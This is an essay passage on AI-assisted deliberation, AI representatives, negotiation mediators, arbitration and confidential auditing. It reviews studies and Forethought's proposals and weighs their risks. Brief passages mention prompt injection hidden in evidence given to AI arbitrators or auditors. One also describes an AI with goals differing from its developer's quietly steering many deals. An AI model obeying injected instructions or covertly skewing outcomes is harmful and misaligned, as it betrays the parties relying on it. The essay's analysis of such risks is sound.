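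Other critics think the machine has the wrong aim. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández argues that its design gives agreement too much weight, confines people to private exchanges with software and leaves them little to do except write and rate opinions. A language model also drafted the trial's questions, although the researchers vetted them. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) adds that endorsement is not a sufficient measure of success, because people must also be able to trace and contest how a statement represents them.

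Publishing several statements instead of one is one way to address the worry about agreement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes a method that produces a slate of statements, each representing an equal share of the group. With 100 people and five statements, each statement would represent 20 people. A slate would show outsiders where the group disagrees, which is arguably more useful against manipulation than a single agreed paragraph.

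People may also endorse a statement because they think a machine must be neutral. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, the philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue that participants' trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes the opposite reaction in a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away and participants trust the mediator too much, the result could be unrepresentative and poorly checked.

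### A test for representing absent people

Most residents will never attend a deliberation, even a short one. An AI representative could take part for them, if we can tell whether it represents them properly. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) proposes that a representative is faithful if the group reaches an outcome that is equivalent, for the people in it, to the one it would have reached with the absent person there.

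The researchers measure representation by the largest gap in expected benefit between the real group's outcomes and those of the group with representatives, across all the decision procedures under consideration. A smaller gap means better representation. They don't require the representative to say what the person would have said, which they consider too strict because two people can word the same objection differently without affecting the decision, and too lax because small errors in what a representative says can build up as the discussion goes on.

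Using records of 1,662 group discussions that had a mediator like the Habermas Machine, researchers trained language models to write the criticisms that particular people would have made of a draft statement. They then gave these to the mediator in place of the real ones. In one example, a participant had accepted a wealth tax but feared that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model, working from that person's earlier opinion, made the same point in different words. When this model's criticisms replaced one person's or the whole group's, the final statements were predicted to win about as much approval as the originals.

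But the test was easy to pass when only one person was absent. Even the weakest model came within 13 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 30 per cent when it replaced the whole group. The researchers noticed that the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so what a single stand-in wrote often made little difference. A representative that said nothing would therefore count as faithful to anyone whose views the group was going to ignore. Someone in a small minority would probably want a stricter test that also checked whether the representative had made their case.

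Other models, not people, scored these results, and the trained models wrote only the criticisms, not the original opinions. Jarrett and colleagues intend such models for simulating deliberations at the design stage and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

Voting allows a more direct check, because researchers can compare a predicted vote with the real one. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained models on people's choices between policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted an individual's other choices better than a rule that assumed everyone backed their own candidate's proposals, and they improved estimates of what the whole group wanted. *LLM Voting* (2024), by Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, tested language models on participatory budgeting, in which residents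 vote on which public projects to fund. It found that the order of the projects on the list affected the models' choices, and that using the models could make the collective result less diverse.

An accurate forecast of the vote total is a weak reason to let AI representatives cast the votes, because errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a project, but their AI representatives vote no for 20 of the supporters and yes for 20 of the opponents. The total in favour is still 60, but 40 people have had a vote cast against their wishes.

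### Habermolt

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys et al., 2026) describes a public website where AI representatives deliberate on behalf of absent users. Each representative first interviews its user in an informal chat and saves what it learns in a text file called its memory. At intervals the user has chosen, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, and writes a short opinion in the user's name. Users can also send it to a particular deliberation, after it interviews them about that topic.

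Representatives can also propose group statements, and each representative ranks all the proposals. Habermolt uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings, as does the Habermas Machine.

| Representatives | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Free every night | Free at weekends | Half price |
| 3 | Free at weekends | Half price | Free every night |
| 2 | Half price | Free every night | Free at weekends |

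The method compares the statements in pairs. "Free every night" beats "free at weekends" by 6 to 3, "free at weekends" beats "half price" by 7 to 2, and "half price" beats "free every night" by 5 to 4. Every statement loses to one of the others, so there is no obvious winner.

The Schulze method settles this by comparing chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. "Free every night" beats "free at weekends" with 6 votes, and "free at weekends" beats "half price" with 7, so the chain from "free every night" to "half price" has a strength of 6. In the other direction, "half price" has only its direct victory, with a strength of 5. "Free every night" also has the stronger chain against "free at weekends", because its direct victory has a strength of 6 and the best chain back, through "half price", has victories of 7 and 5 and so a strength of 5. "Free every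 night" therefore wins. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters when language models write many similar drafts.

Deliberations on Habermolt can continue indefinitely. When someone proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking until each representative reviews it, then recalculates the winner. Users can edit their representative's memory, opinions, rankings and proposals at any time. Users also get a weekly email with one recent action to review, which a language model has picked as the most likely to misrepresent them.

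### What happened on Habermolt

By the time of the report, the site's 159 representatives had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. The researchers scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with texts of the same meaning scoring close to 1. Opinions that representatives wrote without consulting the user were more alike, averaging 0.745, than those that followed an interview on the topic, which averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with "Technical safety governance is".

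Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive. Opinions were just as alike (0.747) when users ran representatives on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models. The researchers suspect that the opinions partly reflected the models' standard view of a topic instead of the user's. If so, this would undermine deliberation as a defence, because the representatives would seem to agree more than their users do. But only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who took part in one may already have had more unusual views.

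Only 8 of the 91 people whose representatives had submitted an opinion on the site ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied, but it seems more likely that most never looked. Those who revised an opinion often toned down claims that were too strong, for instance by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt may have contributed to the overstatement by instructing representatives to state a clear position and avoid phrases such as "however". One user complained of not knowing what an opinion meant.

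Correcting a representative's memory also changed only its future opinions, not those it had already submitted in similar deliberations. If the representative had been active, its user could have many old mistakes to find. The software couldn't distinguish between users who were correcting an error and users who had changed their minds.

Low and colleagues then compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods, using ten deliberations. Two AI judges decided which statements better fitted each user's profile and rated how easily an official could act on them. Habermolt's statements were the most representative but scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable, while those from a single language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

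The two judges gave different results for how much representativeness the specific statements lost. Both compared each method's statement with a plain summary by a single language model. OpenAI's model preferred Habermolt's statement to the summary 62 per cent of the time and the specific statement only 26 per cent of the time. Anthropic's model preferred them 93 and 87 per cent of the time, which suggests a small loss. No users rated the statements, so there is no direct check on which judge is right. There were also few deliberations, and the users had chosen to join a site for AI representatives, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would happen in a town.

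### Steering by the mediator

Whoever writes the group's statement can influence what the group appears to think. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed in the posts, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted opinions in the same direction, so adding a second mediator from another company might not reveal the bias.

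Small shifts can add up when people respond to one another's edited words. In the researchers' mathematical model, each person's opinion is a mixture of their original view and the edited opinions they see, and the AI's edits act like an extra neighbour who never changes their mind. Suppose everyone starts at 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the AI moves each opinion a tenth of the way towards 70. One edit moves an opinion only to 43. But if people give their original view a weight of 20 per cent and the edited opinions they see 80 per cent, everyone's opinion eventually settles at about 49.

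An operator can also deliberately steer what its AI says. The researchers examined X's "Explain this post" feature, in which Grok adds context to posts. On abortion, Grok's context agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts. The researchers traced this bias to a single guideline that X had given the model.

The Habermas Machine has some protection, since participants can criticise a draft and choose between several. But if every draft leans the same way, so will the winner. Tessler and colleagues found that groups whose statements leaned towards one side were not significantly more likely to move to that side. That is reassuring about obvious slant, although their software might have missed subtler changes of wording. A swap test that reversed the majority and minority positions would help too.

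### False participants

Even a perfectly accurate report of participants' views in a deliberation can mislead everyone if some of the participants are fake. In the closest experiment, a non-political game, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*) paired people and AI agents at random for 40 rounds to describe an abstract shape, and rewarded nobody for pushing a particular description. When agents made up a third of the group, they supplied 60.7 per cent of the words in the final shared vocabulary. People also moved towards the agents' descriptions more than the agents moved towards theirs.

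The agents had this influence partly because their initial descriptions were similar and they changed them less. Fake residents running on one model would have the same advantage even without being told what to say. But they might disrupt a group more easily than they could lead it. When agents made up a third of the group, the final descriptions were 23.1 per cent less similar than in all-human groups. Telling the agents to stick to their own descriptions gave them more influence over the ideas but reduced agreement further. People probably also give up their description of a shape more easily than their political views.

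The scoring rule determines what fake participants can achieve. In the Polis example, the proposal for a weekend service scored 0.47. If 25 fake accounts all voted against it and the software put them in their own cluster, the score would be multiplied by 1/27 and fall below 0.02. A rule that protects minorities can therefore let a group of fake accounts block a proposal. The Habermas Machine gives dissenters extra weight, which might also reward someone who only pretends to disagree.

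Real people can lie as well. The Habermas Machine relies on participants to report their views sincerely, and Tessler and colleagues warn that regular users might learn to manipulate the result. A participant could also try prompt injection on the mediator. Forethought thinks keeping the process transparent may be enough, because others can then look for such abuse. But transparency conflicts with the privacy that lets people be frank with a mediator.

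Controlling who takes part is a more dependable protection. The organisers of the British citizens' assembly recruited its 200 members themselves, so nobody could have joined under thousands of names. An open website needs proof that each account belongs to a different person, and a site for AI representatives needs proof that each one represents a real person. Recruitment by lottery is easier to protect but gives up much of the mass participation that AI was supposed to make possible.

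### If nobody's mind changes

Many supporters of deliberation value it because people change their views after hearing good reasons. On Habermolt, users' representatives deliberate without them. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but the researchers cannot tell whether that happens. If it doesn't, the site is closer to a continuous opinion poll than to a deliberation.

Deliberation can help defend against manipulation without changing anyone's position. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase their messages. Both people became more willing to let their opponents express and advocate their views in public, though their own policy views did not change. A manipulator would find it harder to convince such people that the other side is intolerable.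 However, they had talked to an opponent themselves, and there is no evidence that having an AI representative talk for them would have the same effect.

AI can instead moderate discussions in which people speak for themselves. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries, in which people met by video in groups of eight to ten. Software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet members and stepped in when someone was rude, and human experts answered the groups' questions. Because participants hear one another directly, the software has less chance to misreport what they think. But each participant had to spend about ten hours on the process, and AI representatives are meant to save people that time.

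## Reaching agreements and checking that they are kept

Suppose deliberation shows that most drivers and most bus users would accept free night buses at weekends. The town may still not get them, because the council suspects the bus company of inflating its costs and the company doubts that the council will keep paying. Such mistrust helps a manipulator, who can stop a deal by creating doubt without convincing anyone of a particular lie.

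Suppose the café owner's new landlord promises not to let the shop next door to a rival. The owner gains £10,000 from the lease if the landlord keeps the promise and loses £30,000 if not, so signing pays on average only if the chance that the landlord keeps it is above 75 per cent. If the owner puts that chance at 80 per cent, a competitor who wants the site could wreck the deal with a few anonymous stories that lower the owner's estimate to 70 per cent. But if the owner could check on the landlord and leave early, limiting the loss to £5,000, signing would pay at any chance above a third, and the stories would not change the decision.

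### A neutral mediator between bargainers

In Forethought's design for automated negotiation, each side, or its AI representative, talks privately to an AI mediator. The mediator learns what each side wants without telling the other, then looks for terms both would like and proposes them. A trusted third party would run the mediator. Where the stakes are high, cryptography and published code would replace some of that trust.

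A mediator is most useful when the two sides care about different things. The landlord might mainly want a long lease, while the café owner mainly wants three rent-free months to fit out the kitchen. Each may hide their priority for fear that the other will demand a large concession in return. A mediator that knows both priorities could propose a five-year lease with three rent-free months.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a version of this with 344 people who negotiated the sale of a web domain in pairs. After some pairs had made a deal, an AI system interviewed each person separately and proposed a revision, which took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the first deals could have been better for both people, because either could have kept the original terms. Some people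 may have accepted just because an AI recommended the change, though. The AI also joined only after a deal, so the result doesn't show whether it could have helped pairs who failed to agree.

A mediator needs to understand what people want. In one test scenario, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) found that software inferred people's preferences with a typical error of 0.61, compared with 0.95 for human mediators. The software and the human mediators were about equally good at making people feel prepared to negotiate. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) tested mediation in live arguments between human sellers and an AI buyer, with either an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. The human mediators were online workers, so the experiment can't show how AI compares with professionals.

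### What private information costs

Even a perfect mediator depends on what people tell it, and they often gain by exaggerating. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this limits any bargaining procedure. They considered a seller with one item and a potential buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them but not to the other, the ranges of possible values overlap, and either can refuse to take part. Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, unless an outsider puts in money.

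The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and AI mediators, because a mediator could reproduce the result of any procedure by asking both sides what the item is worth to them and working out how each would have bargained. So it is enough to study mediators to whom both sides have reason to tell the truth. But a buyer who admits to valuing the item highly risks paying more, and a seller who admits to valuing it little risks receiving less. To make honesty worthwhile, the mediator has to give each side a large enough share of the gain from the trade, and the shares required add up to more than the whole gain.

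In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by *d*, a sale creates a gain of *d*, and the probability density of that gap is 1 − *d*. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, the expected gain is the integral of *d*(1 − *d*) from 0 to 1, which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best procedure without a subsidy makes a sale only when the gap is at least 1/4. Starting the integral at 1/4 gives an expected gain of 9/64.

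| Rule | When a sale happens | Expected gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | The buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule with private values | The buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it | 1/8 | 75% |

The best rule loses about 44 per cent of the worthwhile sales but only 16 per cent of the gain, because the lost sales are the ones with the smallest gains. Completing every worthwhile sale would require a subsidy of at least 1/6, which equals the total gain from those sales.

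In one procedure that reaches 9/64, both sides name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the café owner's old espresso machine could be worth anything from £0 to £1,000 to either side, and is in fact worth £400 to the owner and £600 to the buyer. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing strategy, the owner asks for £517 and the buyer offers £483. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them £200 better off in total.

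A simple alternative is to post a price that both sides can accept or refuse, which gives neither any reason to lie. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang and Vondrák, 2019) showed that if the buyer's and seller's values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average secures at least half of the possible gain. In the standard example it secures three quarters, and the best possible mediator could add only another 9 percentage points. A mediator probably has more to offer when a deal involves several issues, as the lease does. Forethought accepts that people will sometimes have reason to mislead a mediator, and aims for a design in which lying rarely benefits them, or they can't easily tell when it would.

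### What verification would change

If the mediator could verify both values, it could approve every worthwhile sale at a price halfway between them and achieve the full 1/6. It could also achieve this by verifying only the seller's value, setting the price at that value and letting the buyer decide, but the buyer would then get the entire gain. Any other fully efficient rule has the same result, because the buyer's value is still private and the buyer needs a reason to report it honestly. Someone who lets the mediator verify their value when the other side does not can therefore expect to do badly, so a mediator should ask both sides to disclose together.

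A mediator could confirm a rival offer for a café site, a repair bill or last year's takings, but it can't look up what the site is worth to its owner, because that depends partly on the owner's preferences. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that, in the settings it covers, letting someone choose whether to reveal checkable evidence can lead to many different outcomes, including some that are nearly the best possible for that person. Checkable facts therefore make better deals possible but don't determine who benefits. They can also put pressure on people to reveal things they would rather keep private. If healthy customers show an insurer their genetic tests, the insurer may assume that those who don't are at high risk.

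Bargaining can also fail when nobody has any secrets. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes AI systems that can make binding commitments before they negotiate. If one has committed to taking no less than 50 per cent and the other to no less than 70, they will end up in conflict even though each knows exactly what the other wants. An AI system might avoid learning about the other's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first.

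For this reason, a mediator might need some say over what happens before the bargaining starts. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose mediating people's choice of AI agents. In an invented example, two parties each choose a cheap or an expensive model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without mediation, both choose the cheap model, the second party adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If the mediator bans the tool, the first gets 4.62 and the second 3.85. The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second party is slightly worse off and would probably refuse the ban unless the first shared some of the gain.

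### AI arbitration

An agreement is worth little if enforcing it costs too much. Suppose the landlord wrongly keeps the café owner's £2,000 deposit and a hearing would cost £5,000. The owner will probably give up, and a landlord who expects this can make promises without intending to keep them. Arbitration, in which the parties agree to accept a private decision-maker's ruling, is usually meant to be cheaper than going to court. Forethought thinks AI could make it cheap enough for small disputes.

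In its design, software reads the contract when the parties sign and confirms with them what it means. If they have a dispute, it gathers messages and payment records, interviews both sides, considers how different reasonable people would see the case, and explains its ruling. For a small fee, the loser could submit more evidence and have the system re-examine the case in more depth. For a larger fee, the loser could bring in a human. The system could also pay the winner from money the parties had deposited in advance, and impose a small penalty on anyone who had almost certainly forged evidence.

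The closest existing service is much more cautious. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no hearing (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this was the first time a major arbitration body had used AI to generate awards (arbitrators' rulings). The association trained the system on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards.

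The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes software that helps a human arbitrator decide a dispute if both parties agree to use it. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, then correct the software's summaries of them. The software analyses the main issues, and the arbitrator comments on the analysis. The software then drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties can correct a misreading of their case, but they never see the analysis or the draft, so they can't tell how much of the ruling came from the software.

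The association advertises early results in which cases take 20 to 25 per cent less time and cost 35 to 45 per cent less. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the service had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to choose it. The same article already quoted these savings in May, so they can be based on very few finished cases. More people may choose the service as they gain experience with AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more, although people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it.

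The association also sells a simulator that uses one side's documents to predict how an arbitrator might see the case. If both sides got similar predictions, they might settle. But a well-funded party could run dozens of drafts through the simulator to find the wording that gets the most favourable prediction. The human arbitrator is the main protection against this.

Courts may insist that humans decide disputes. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in which AI had invented every legal citation (Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026)). Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* calls it apparently the first such ruling by a state court on an AI-drafted award. The court objected because the arbitrator had let AI do part of the deciding. It held that a legal error alone was no reason to annul, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec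 court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains.

Under that ruling, the American service would probably be acceptable, but Forethought's, which involves people only on appeal, probably would not. The invented citations made the arbitrator's reliance on AI obvious. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone would detect such reliance without a mistake like that, and an arbitrator who approved every draft unread might never be found out.

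Current models can summarise a file, apply a contract and draft a ruling. Forethought thinks they can't yet reliably judge conflicting digital evidence about physical events, such as two sets of photographs of the same kitchen floor, and suggests starting with disputes that happen entirely online. Nobody can yet prove that an AI arbitrator is neutral, though swapping the landlord's and tenant's names in a case would reveal crude favouritism.

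### Confidential monitoring

Arbitration settles a dispute after someone notices a breach, while confidential monitoring is meant to reveal breaches that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose the café's rent goes up if its yearly takings pass £300,000. The landlord wants proof of the takings, but the café owner doesn't want the landlord to see the accounts.

Under Forethought's design, the two sides would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the question it should answer. The auditor would read the till records, bank statements and invoices, and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then send both sides its answer, with a note on how complete its access was and whether anyone had tried to mislead it. The operator would then delete the data.

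The answers themselves can give away secrets. If the landlord could keep asking whether takings were above a given figure, ten yes-or-no answers would place them within £1,000 on a scale from nothing to £1 million. The parties therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as their subject. Another problem is that, after deletion, nobody can recheck the auditor's work if the landlord doubts it. The owner could keep the records and the auditor could publish a hash of them, so that a second auditor could confirm it was reading the same files.

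A trusted accountancy firm could offer a basic version now, since current models can read large sets of documents and answer questions about them. Forethought suggests starting with financial audits, checks that a company in a lawsuit has withheld only legally protected documents, and proof that goods come from ethical suppliers. The parties would rely on the firm to run the agreed software, keep the data private and delete it.

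Rival governments checking each other's weapons programmes would have no such firm to trust. They would need hardware that could prove which program was running and that the program had neither leaked nor kept any data. Forethought thinks that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation doesn't exist yet, and it ranks confidential monitoring as the hardest of its six main designs. The auditor would also have to detect a complete set of forged records, which AI makes easier to produce. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect a fake environment. It also imagines robots eventually interviewing staff and visiting offices, which would be much harder to fake than invoices.

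### Oversight of public bodies

Structured transparency lets an outsider learn an agreed fact from private data without seeing the rest. Confidential monitoring does this between parties who both want a deal. Forethought also wants to apply structured transparency to public bodies, which may not want to be checked.

Forethought gives the example of the British Post Office, which from 1999 used an accounting system called Horizon that sometimes showed money missing from branches when none was. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, and hundreds of people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, had internal records of errors in the software. Forethought argues that an AI system with access to such records could have compared them with the Post Office's public statements and reported the contradiction to an oversight body years earlier.

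This would have depended on which records the AI system could read. An auditor with only the branch accounts would have found the same false shortfalls and might have confirmed the accusations. It would have needed the error records, which a private contractor held, or enough data to notice that honest people in many branches were reporting the same unexplained losses. Someone would also have had to act on the warning. Forethought's claim that the prosecutions were avoidable is plausible, but access to the records and the authority to act would have mattered at least as much as AI.

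The simplest version would give existing oversight bodies a faster way to read documents they can already demand. Models can do this now, and people would still review any serious finding. Forethought proposes testing such tools on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of the failed energy company Enron. It also suggests helping American inspectors general, who investigate government agencies from within, check whether agencies have good reasons for withholding documents.

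The more ambitious version would continuously copy a public body's records into a secure system that no person could read in full. AI would compare the records with press releases and budgets and publish its findings. Parliament or Congress would probably have to require this. Even then, a dishonest body could alter its records before submitting them. False alarms could harm innocent officials or make a department with an ordinary number of mistakes look corrupt. Forethought suggests letting the accused respond with further data before the findings are published.

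### Finding weaknesses in rules

Forethought uses the term "charter tech" for software that analyses constitutions, company charters and voting rules. The software would work out who gains power under a set of rules, look for ways to abuse the rules and suggest safer wording. Suppose the town sets up a board to run its night buses. Under the draft rules, the chair can call a meeting at a day's notice and a majority of those present can change the budget. The software might show that a chair with two allies could call a meeting on a bank holiday, when few others would attend, and vote to cut the service. It might then suggest a minimum attendance.

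Language models can already do simple checks of this kind. Predicting how people will behave under new rules is harder, so Forethought suggests testing predictions on communities that change their rules often, such as open-source software projects.

### Cartels, plotters and compromised AI

All these tools help people trust one another, so they could also help many harmful schemes that now fail for lack of trust. Three bakers who agree to charge at least £4 a loaf can each profit by secretly charging £3.50, which is one reason cartels break down. A confidential auditor with access to their tills could assure each baker that the other two were keeping to the agreement.

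People planning a coup have to find allies without alerting someone loyal to the government. Forethought's background networking tool, which would privately match people with compatible wishes, could introduce them to each other. A confidential mediator could then hold each person's promise to join until enough others had made it, so nobody would have to risk going first. Forethought itself lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots as dangers, along with AI companies colluding against everyone else. It also worries that people may become more selfish if automatic enforcement replaces the social habits that now encourage cooperation.

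The tools also give attackers a new target. A mediator holds both sides' secrets, so breaking into one system exposes both. Attackers could also hide instructions in the evidence given to an arbitrator or auditor, which is a form of prompt injection. An AI system whose goals differed from its developer's could do more damage. If it acted as representative, mediator and auditor in thousands of deals, it could influence many of them without any one deal looking suspicious.

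One precaution is to run the same case through several models, including older and simpler ones, and have people investigate any differences in the results. This would catch a fault in one model but not a weakness they all share. A false certificate from a trusted auditor could also deceive people more effectively than the rumours it was meant to counter, because they would have stopped checking for themselves.

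### Whether some designs favour defenders

Forethought answers the dual-use objection by arguing that the benefits are very large, that someone will build these tools anyway, and that careful builders can choose versions that help defenders more than attackers. It isn't sure which versions those are and invites others to work it out. One useful way to compare them is by whether they still work when outsiders know about the agreement. Unlike a cartel, most honest groups can let the public know what they have agreed, even if their data stays private.

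Group facilitation does well on this test if its results are public, and Forethought gives it as an example with little potential for misuse. Private mediation is riskier, because two competitors could use it to fix prices as easily as a landlord and tenant could agree a lease. An operator could refuse such cases and keep records for investigators, but people with legitimate secrets would then have to trust the operator more.

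A cartel gains little from arbitration that relies on courts to enforce its rulings, because courts will not normally enforce a price-fixing agreement. Forethought's optional automatic payments would remove that obstacle, particularly if the parties deposited cryptocurrency that no court could easily reach. A version without automatic payments would favour defenders more, though its rulings would be slower and more expensive to enforce.

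Confidential monitoring is the hardest to defend. An operator could publish the questions it answers while keeping the data private. Publishing "Did every baker charge at least £4?" would reveal the cartel, while publishing a question about a café's takings would reveal almost nothing. But this requires an operator who can publish or refuse questions. Secure hardware that let hostile governments do without a trusted operator would also be useful to criminals. Background networking has a similar conflict, since keeping people's wishes private protects them from surveillance but also hides collusion.

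Oversight of public bodies is easier to defend, because it exposes powerful institutions to scrutiny and is of little use to a cartel. The main risk is that a government takes control of the oversight body and uses it against opponents, or extends the system to private citizens. Laws that limit the system to institutions and let it release only findings would help, but a government determined to misuse it might repeal them.

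Forethought also considers charter tech robustly good if everyone has access to it. That seems right while people are still drafting the rules, because they can fix a flaw by changing a sentence. It is less convincing for rules already in force, because amending a constitution may take a two-thirds majority and several years, while one official can exploit a loophole the day the software finds it. Giving everyone the same tool wouldn't remove that advantage, so analysts might do better to report serious flaws privately to those who can fix them, as security researchers do with software.

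The argument that someone will build these tools anyway is strongest for negotiation and arbitration tools, because companies will pay for them. Forethought expects weaker commercial demand for confidential monitoring and asks governments and philanthropists to fund it. A funder therefore can't assume a monitoring tool would have been built without its money, and has more reason to decide who may use the tool before paying for it.

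## The argument for building defences before they are needed

Whether someone would build a defence anyway is part of a larger question about timing. Forethought argues that defences need to be in use before manipulation becomes severe, and that people should therefore start on them now. The argument has five premises:

1. Manipulation will grow as AI becomes more capable.
2. Markets will supply the defences late.
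3. Adoption takes longer than AI progress allows.
4. Damage to public reasoning makes later repair harder.
5. Targeted work can bring the defences forward.

The argument can still hold if some of these premises are false. If the damage turned out to be easy to repair later, late defences would still leave people unprotected for a while, but the harm would be temporary. But if targeted work made no difference, there would be no reason to start early, even if all the other premises were true.

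### More manipulation and slow markets

The persuasion experiments only partly support the claim that manipulation will grow with capability. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, far more computing power made models only slightly more persuasive, and most of the persuasive effect faded within months.

The amount of manipulation seems more certain to grow than the persuasive power of each conversation, because AI could widen manipulation's reach. Forethought points out that if people come to deal with the world mainly through AI systems, someone who alters those systems can influence all their users at once. A company might do this unintentionally by using its own profits as a training signal without considering how that would slant the answers. More capable agents could also run the five thousand fake accounts in the bridge example with little human help.

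Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) predicts that companies will build most valuable applications soon after they become feasible, and that probably no one could bring an important one forward by decades. Outside effort might speed up obviously profitable products by only weeks or a few months, but products that are hard to imagine or hard to sell by many months or even years.

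Defences are often hard to sell because much of their benefit goes to people who don't pay for them. If reliability scores made politicians more careful, for instance, everyone would gain, including people who had never looked at a score. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* adds that current models could support several useful tools that nobody has built. But these tools may not exist because few people want them, in which case building them sooner would achieve little.

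Companies have supplied some defences quickly. X runs an AI note writer, and the American Arbitration Association sells AI-assisted rulings. Markets may be more likely to supply the wrong products than to supply the right ones late, since people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred chatbots that flattered them. The premise that markets will supply defences too late is most convincing for confidential monitoring and reliability tracking, which have few obvious buyers.

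### The timing, with numbers

Suppose a harmful capability and the defence against it both become feasible in month 12, and adoption of the defence takes 18 months. If adoption starts in month 12, it finishes in month 30, and people lack full protection for 18 months. If it starts in month 2, it finishes in month 20, and they lack full protection for 8 months.

The head start helps even more if people join at a steady rate. By month 12, 56 per cent of people (10 ÷ 18) would already be using the defence, and the average time without protection would fall from 9 months to 1.8. If most people joined only towards the end, the averages would be closer to 18 and 8 months.

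However, the full defence doesn't exist in month 2, so the early users would start with a weaker version. Their head start helps only if their habits and trust carry over to the better version. If half of the head start carried over, the gap would be 13 months instead of 8.

How much a gap matters depends on how fast AI improves during it. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. METR (2026) had put the doubling time for the six years to 2025 at about seven months. The table shows how much the horizon would grow during a delay at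 each rate.

| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 18 months | 32 times | 5.9 times |

The best public models can now handle tasks of about 27 hours when the answers are checkable. At the faster rate, a defence designed for those models and released six months late would face models that could handle tasks of about 86 hours.

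The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. That would put the six-month growth factor between about 2.9 and 3.6. The horizons are less certain, and a systematic error in the human task times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

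The trend is harder to interpret outside the test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than the trend predicts, so a six-month delay may matter less in ordinary work than the table suggests. A software benchmark also doesn't measure manipulation directly. Being able to work three times as long would probably let a model run a longer campaign unaided, but it wouldn't make the model three times as persuasive.

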